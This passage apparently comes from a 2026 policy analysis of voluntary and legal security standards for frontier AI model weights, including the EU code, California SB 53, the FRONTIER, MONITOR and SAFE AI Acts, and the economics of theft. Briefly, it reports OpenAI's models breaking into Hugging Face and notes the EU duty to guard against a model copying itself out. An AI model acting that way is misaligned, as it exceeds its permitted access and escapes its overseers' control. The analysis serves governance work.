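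No one enforces the voluntary safety pact that Trump and AI CEOs signed. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Each company's board supervises that company's compliance. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which could supervise all the companies if it gets staff and access.

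Views differ on how much the pact settles. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the commitment in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

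The pact's most useful feature for security may be the promise to meet and agree on standards. If the six companies agreed that the outside auditor should use RAND's planned SL3 standard, the third layer would have the requirements it now lacks. They could do this without a new law or another summit.

### Britain's plan for shared practice

The British government is trying to help write a standard against which developers can be measured. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests frontier models before release. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, sets out which technical practices and controls the institute considers most urgent and how it will develop them with companies and other governments. The prime minister had promised in September to work toward standards for developing the most capable systems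 securely.

The AI Security Institute argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. This is consistent with the argument for protecting checkpoints as well as finished models. The institute hopes shared practice will later develop into formal technical standards, but it does not want to impose requirements.

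This order of work lets engineers try a control on a working cluster, and drop it if it fails, before a standards body settles the wording. But the institute depends on the companies' cooperation throughout. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. They think its access to unreleased models is under threat, and its whole approach depends on that access.

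A further British-led pledge followed in December. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a foundation drafted after King Charles III invited the industry to Scotland. The principles concern a "human-centred approach" to AI in general and are too broad for an assessor to test a company's cyber or physical security against them. Companies such as Anthropic and Google have now signed four overlapping sets of commitments in about three and a half years (in 2023, at the Seoul summit, in September and in December), without a common test of their security under any of them.

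### How the law uses voluntary standards

Two laws already rely, in different ways, on documents that companies write or choose to sign. The difference affects how much security each law produces.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate". A developer can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 or by proving that it has reached the same result in another way. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

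The code's security duties are more concrete than any of the five company policies:

- **A security goal.** The developer must name the attackers its defenses should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders, and the goal must take account of what its models can do now and will soon be able to do.
- **Stored weights.** It must keep a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and restrict entry to the data center. It should decrypt them only in temporary memory and use confidential computing while they are in use.
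- **Access through software.** It must give people and programs only the access they need and harden the interfaces that reach the weights, for example by limiting how fast data can come out.
- **Insiders.** It must check the background of people who can reach the weights, guard against a model that tries to copy itself out, and look for tampering in training data.
- **Outside tests.** It must have its security reviewed and attacked by testers, and watch its network for intruders.

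A signer may replace one of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose. The duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and they don't apply to a model weaker than one that anyone can already download.

The minimum list of attackers resembles RAND's SL3. It includes criminals and insiders but doesn't explicitly mention a state that makes the company a priority target. METR also quotes a rule requiring developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Describing the next tier in advance gives a developer less excuse for being surprised by it, but the developer would still have to build any facilities that the tier may require, such as a shielded hall.

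California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text METR quotes, such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework for its frontier models. On security, the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. It must also describe how the developer uses national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

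The law makes a voluntary policy enforceable, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published framework. But it sets no minimum level of security, and a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The developer can also redact details to protect its security. The safest legal course may be to promise less, since a company that promises to withstand crime syndicates breaks the law if it fails, and a violation is much harder to prove if it promised only "appropriate" measures.

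The two laws also differ on what a company must report after a theft. The European code calls for companies to report a serious security breach involving a model's weights to the EU's AI Office within about five days. California's law counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a company would probably not have to report a theft by a government that secretly copied a model and kept it for its own research.

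Courts may settle part of this before lawmakers do. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defense. Each side in such a case can now cite whichever company policy suits it, but a finished SL3 standard would give the judge a common reference. The standard would also matter under Senate Bill 53, because a developer that ignored it would have to publish a framework that visibly omitted it.

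## The arguments for voluntary standards and against them

Most pledges and laws so far let developers decide how much security to buy. Supporters of voluntary standards expect a good published standard to improve that decision. They argue that a theft harms people other than the developer, that buildings and chips take years to change, that a shared specification gives buyers more influence over suppliers, and that experts can revise a standard faster than a legislature can revise a law. Each claim is at least partly true, but most are better arguments for having a standard than for keeping it voluntary.

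### Who pays for a theft

Nevo argues that a company suffers "only a fraction of the potential harm" from a compromised AI system. A thief could, for example, use a stolen model to attack a hospital or a bank that never did business with the developer. IAPS supports Nevo's point, concluding that companies "are likely to underinvest in security".

The reasoning is sound, but nobody has measured the harm to outsiders, because there is no proven theft of a frontier model's weights. Developers also control much of what outsiders learn. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but an intelligence agency would have been better able to judge.

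Suppose a developer is deciding whether to buy a security measure that costs $500 million and cuts the chance of a theft by 5 percentage points over its lifetime. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else another $30 billion.

| | Counting only the developer's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $5 billion | $35 billion |
| Expected saving from the measure | $250 million | $1.75 billion |
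| Cost of the measure | $500 million | $500 million |
| Result | $250 million worse off | $1.25 billion better off |

A developer that considers only its own costs and benefits won't buy the measure, although society would gain more than three times its cost. Publishing a standard that recommends the measure doesn't change these figures. The standard might save the developer some design work, but the developer would break even only if the standard halved the cost.

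Four other policies could close the gap:

- **Subsidy.** A government grant of a little over $250 million would make the measure worth buying. The government might also end up paying companies that would have bought it anyway.
- **Liability.** If the developer had to pay $5 billion of the $30 billion that others lose, the measure would break even. But a spy's theft may stay secret. If only one theft in five came to light, the developer would have to pay $25 billion for each discovered theft to have the same incentive, which might bankrupt it.
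- **Insurance.** An insurer that covers only the developer's own $5 billion loss saves $250 million when the developer installs the measure, so it can't offer a large enough discount. Insurance helps only if the policy also covers harm to others, and a developer has little reason to buy such a policy unless it is liable for that harm.
- **Purchasing rules.** A government or large customer could reserve contracts for developers that have the measure. Those contracts would have to bring in more than $250 million in extra profit.

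A standard makes all four easier to use. A grant program has to define what it pays for, and insurers and customers need something to check. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says government-backed best practices can also help clarify what counts as "reasonable care" in a liability case. A published standard therefore helps, but someone still has to give companies a financial reason to meet it.

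### Why the work has to start early

Nevo writes that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI from hostile states, the country would "still be years away from being able to do so". CSET thinks that even developing the option of protecting some weights from states could take years, because it is hard to protect a model that huge numbers of untrusted people use. IAPS points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features can't be put off. Meanwhile, the companies that run AI data centers raised their spending on physical assets by 40 percent from 2022 to 2024.

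This is the strongest of the four arguments because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the harm from theft. Lead times don't make voluntary adoption more likely, though. A standard published in 2027 could reach architects before a new law does, but they could still ignore it. Nevo wants the country to create "optionality" by developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use them. The proposal doesn't specify whether companies would adopt these tools by choice, for a reward or under a legal requirement.

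Even keeping the option to strengthen security later costs money, since a developer has to pay now for space, power and shielding it may never use. It could keep the cost down by installing only what would be very hard to add later, such as continuous walls, and waiting to hire the extra guards.

### Whether experts move faster than Congress

A shared specification can lead chip makers to add protections that no single buyer could get. It also lets each buyer ask for the same protections independently, which is legally safer than agreeing to boycott a supplier, because US antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. IAPS suggests writing the standard in phases, from today's best practice up to protection against attacks by states. Suppliers could then see what buyers will want next, but they would have little reason to prepare if buyers kept accepting hardware that fell short.

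Experts would have to keep such a specification up to date. Andrew Freedman, who heads the organization Fathom, supports a bill that relies on independent verifiers. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," Freedman said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

Congress has recently drafted AI bills quickly but has been slow to pass them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill to oversee frontier developers, went from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

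Standards bodies aren't especially fast either. A year after the AI Action Plan, NIST had only a first draft on AI data centers. Companies can change their own policies fastest, but that speed also let Anthropic narrow a security promise just before it took effect.

A law can also leave the details to people who can revise them. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a Commerce Department official to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. The official would have to follow the usual federal rulemaking procedure, which normally includes public comment, but Congress would not have to vote again. The need for frequent revision is therefore a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a much weaker one for making compliance optional.

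### What the industry and Nevo asked for

The Frontier Model Forum represents the leading developers. Its members in March 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That month it sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan in *Response to the Request for Information* (2025). It called the science of AI security and safety "still nascent" and asked the government to fund better ways of measuring what models can do and managing their risks. It also wanted the United States to lead on international standards, share information about national security risks, and support voluntary testing by government experts before and after a model's release.

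The Forum did not ask for a security standard for weights or data centers, or for money to help companies meet one. Its submission was short, and it has its own program on securing frontier models, so the omission doesn't prove that its members would oppose such a standard. But its requests mostly concern what people could do with a model, such as making a biological weapon. Granting them would do little to change the developer's decision in the invented example.

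Nevo is more concerned with what attackers could do to the model, and wants the White House to coordinate a national program over two to three years. For facilities, it would have three stages:

1. Government agencies study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, what it would require and whether they could convert an existing site.
2. The Defense or Energy Department builds small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. These could also serve as emergency shelters for a model whose importance becomes clear only after training.
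3. The government builds full-scale SL5 sites with private partners. It would own them and have partners help run them, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would also stage test attacks on important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. Commercial testers can't legally or practically copy everything a foreign intelligence service does, so these exercises would test SL5 much better than commercial testing does.

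Nevo expects the full-scale sites to cost tens of billions of dollars, which might pay for one or two sites the size of Abilene. The program is in effect a very large subsidy, so it addresses underinvestment more directly than anything the Forum requested. However, taxpayers would pay costs that developers would bear under liability.

### If competitors refuse to comply

The most common objection is that a company that spends heavily on security will lose to one that doesn't. In the invented example, the careful developer ends up $250 million worse off than a careless competitor, even before counting delays to its research. Critics therefore want rules that bind everyone. Rep. Sara Jacobs says "No industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford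 to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff compares AI to social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* calls catastrophic risks "too consequential to leave optional".

The 2023 White House commitments give the critics some support, since companies disclosed little about how they protected their weights. But companies can evidently slow down without a law requiring it. In September 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI stopped training its strongest models for a time and promised, as Anthropic had, to develop AI more slowly. That pause came during intense public alarm, however. Outsiders can also eventually tell whether a company has released a new model, but not easily whether it has limited the data leaving a weight enclave, so a company could neglect that limit with much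 less embarrassment.

The government can also press companies without passing a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, who will still need a security standard to audit against.

Defenders of voluntary standards reply that a binding rule needs a workable text and enough inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly warns that a proposed requirement for government assessment before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. That is a good reason to test controls voluntarily first, but it doesn't show that they should stay voluntary.

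Unlike many other safety measures, security protects the company's own lead. A developer that keeps criminals and disgruntled staff away from its weights gets much of the benefit itself, so many companies may adopt SL3 without a legal requirement. SL4 and SL5 cost far more, and more of their benefit goes to other people, so critics are probably right that too few companies would adopt a purely voluntary standard at those levels.

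### If large companies write the rules

Large developers have the engineers to serve on standards committees and the money to meet the resulting standards. A hypothetical $500 million security measure would cost 1 percent of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 50 percent for one with $1 billion. If customers and insurers demanded the measure, the smaller company might have to leave the market and lose its customers to the larger company that helped write the standard.

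Audits add another burden. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act because its audits and data sharing "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Hedger was criticizing mandatory audits, but a small company could face the same risk if its largest customer insisted on an audit that the law didn't require.

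A standard can reduce this problem by asking less of companies whose models pose less danger. The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses company size for a similar purpose:

| Category | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
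| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus assessment by a licensed verification organization |

These thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but company size is a poor measure of how much a model needs protection. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training became ten times cheaper, a company might build a very dangerous model for $100 million and have none of the bill's duties.

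A voluntary standard could set the security level by what the model can do, and let small developers meet it by renting space in a site that already complies. Smaller companies should also have seats on the committee and a chance to comment on its drafts. Even then, some companies could not afford SL5. A small company whose model needs that much protection may have to work with a larger company or the government, and the resulting loss of independence is a real drawback of strict security.

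### Slower research and concentrated power

Strict security can slow a developer's work so much that the delay hurts the developer more than a theft would. Nevo replies that creating the option of SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress. This is largely true of a research program or a pilot site, but working under SL5 every day does slow progress. The best defense of the delay is that a developer can reserve the strictest rules for the few models that need them.

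The concern about power is harder to answer, because under SL5 a small group of approved people would control a model that almost nobody else could examine. A company's leaders could use it to gain political or commercial influence, perhaps without their staff knowing. At Nevo's government-owned sites, a president or a security agency might have the same opportunity.

Weak security can also upset the balance of power, because the most capable thieves can steal the model. Two-person rules restrict executives too, at least if the custodians are willing to refuse an improper order. CSET also proposes making public who has access to abilities, such as hacking and military strategy, that could help individuals consolidate power. It would give employees a secure way to tell the government when a company breaks its stated commitments, and legal protection from retaliation.

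A security standard could require a developer to publish how many people may use its most capable model, for what purposes, and who outside the company can verify this. The disclosure would be of very little use to a spy, and it would give outsiders some warning if access narrowed to a handful of executives, though it could not force those executives to share control.

### If rivals can copy models without stealing them

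Some critics doubt that weights deserve so much protection when rivals can use distillation and other developers publish their weights. If an open-weight model matches today's best closed model within a year, a thief gains at most a year's advantage, and a developer could spend billions protecting something that soon loses its value.

In the invented example, the $500 million measure is worth its cost to society as long as a theft would cost outsiders more than $5 billion. The example assumes a loss of $30 billion, so the measure would be a bad purchase for society only if distillation and open models reduced that loss by more than five-sixths.

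Distillation and open models may weaken the case for protecting the weights of an older model that is already on public sale. They are less likely to do so for a model the developer uses only internally, because outsiders can't query it and there may be no open model that matches it. A thief with the weights can also run the original at full strength, remove its safeguards and study how it works. A few months' lead could matter a great deal if the model is unusually good at finding software flaws. The case for protecting integrity and availability is unaffected, because attackers who want to sabotage a training run aren't trying to copy the model.

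Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that lawmakers from both parties want NIST to help counter these attacks. One of the bill's sponsors said that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for US companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

### If only governments can stop states

A company can't arrest spies, read foreign intelligence reports or shoot down drones. Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data center "is unlikely to happen without US government support". On this view, a voluntary SL5 standard leaves private companies to defend against a foreign state, which only another state could do, and lets the government avoid its own responsibility.

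Government control wouldn't guarantee success either. IAPS notes that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Government help also works better when a company already has its own security measures in place. An intelligence agency can warn a developer about a spy, but the warning is of limited use if the developer has no record of which files that person opened.

The objection is persuasive about the parts of SL5 that need state powers, and a standard should identify those parts. It could list what the developer must install and, separately, what it must arrange with a government. An assessor could then award SL5 only if both lists were complete. Without the second list, a company might buy every protection available to private companies and advertise that it is protected against foreign states, without the government help it also needs.

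### Three bills in Congress

Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI in early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they would control models, and they give much less attention to protecting the models from thieves:

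| Bill | Stage | Main controls on models | Rules on the developer's own security |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; revised version released in November | Independent verification organizations; no binding federal safety standards | In the July text, a published plan for protecting weights and a yearly audit |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Government approval before release; independent verification organizations | None that Hashim and colleagues describe |
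| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; government safety standards | None that Hashim and colleagues describe |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Like California's law, it would have developers write, publish and follow their own frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus around that approach.

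The July text would require the framework to explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, and how it uses widely accepted industry practices. A finished SL3 standard could therefore become the normal reference for those practices. The text defines any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident". California's law counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury, so the federal definition covers espionage much better. But the July text does not specify what kind of attacker the developer's defenses must withstand or what security level they must meet.

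That version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, and its security clauses may change again before a vote.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, dated December 3 in a release on Targeted News Service, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would be a strong incentive because a company couldn't earn money from the model without approval. But a spy could steal a checkpoint months before the developer applied, so the regulator would have to make earlier protection of the weights a condition of approval.

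The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models earlier, before a company used them internally as well as before it released them. The evaluators would work inside the company, which could help them notice poor security. But they would also add to the number of people with access to unreleased models, so they would need the same vetting and escorts as the developer's own staff. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would let CAISI limit how quickly developers increase their models' abilities. A slower pace might give security teams time to catch up.

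The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability may not cover a thief who deliberately uses a stolen model to attack a bank. If it doesn't, the developer in the invented example would still leave the $30 billion loss to outsiders out of its decision.

Timing is a problem for all three. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be September 2028 even if Congress passed it in March 2027. Developers will choose sites and order chips well before that. A voluntary standard could guide those decisions, and the new regulator could later adopt the parts that worked.

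### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence would narrow some of these disputes. The two sides disagree about how much a theft would harm outsiders, how quickly open models catch up, and how many companies would follow a costly standard that their competitors ignored. They also don't know how much each measure reduces the chance of theft. In the invented example, a reduction of about 1.4 percentage points would be enough to justify the $500 million cost to society, but nobody has tested a frontier developer's defenses well enough to tell a 1-point reduction from a 5-point one. Regular government break-in tests and confidential reports of thefts would help answer these questions.

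Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimates. People differ on whether a developer should pay for harm that a thief causes, whether taxpayers should share the cost of defending against foreign states, and how much privacy a company may ask its staff to give up. Someone who fears concentrated power may accept a higher risk of theft in exchange for more openness, while someone who fears a hostile state may give up openness to reduce that risk.

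The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines acceptable risk by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Tests can improve the estimate of either, but they can't determine whether benefits to a developer's customers should be weighed against a danger to people who never agreed to it.
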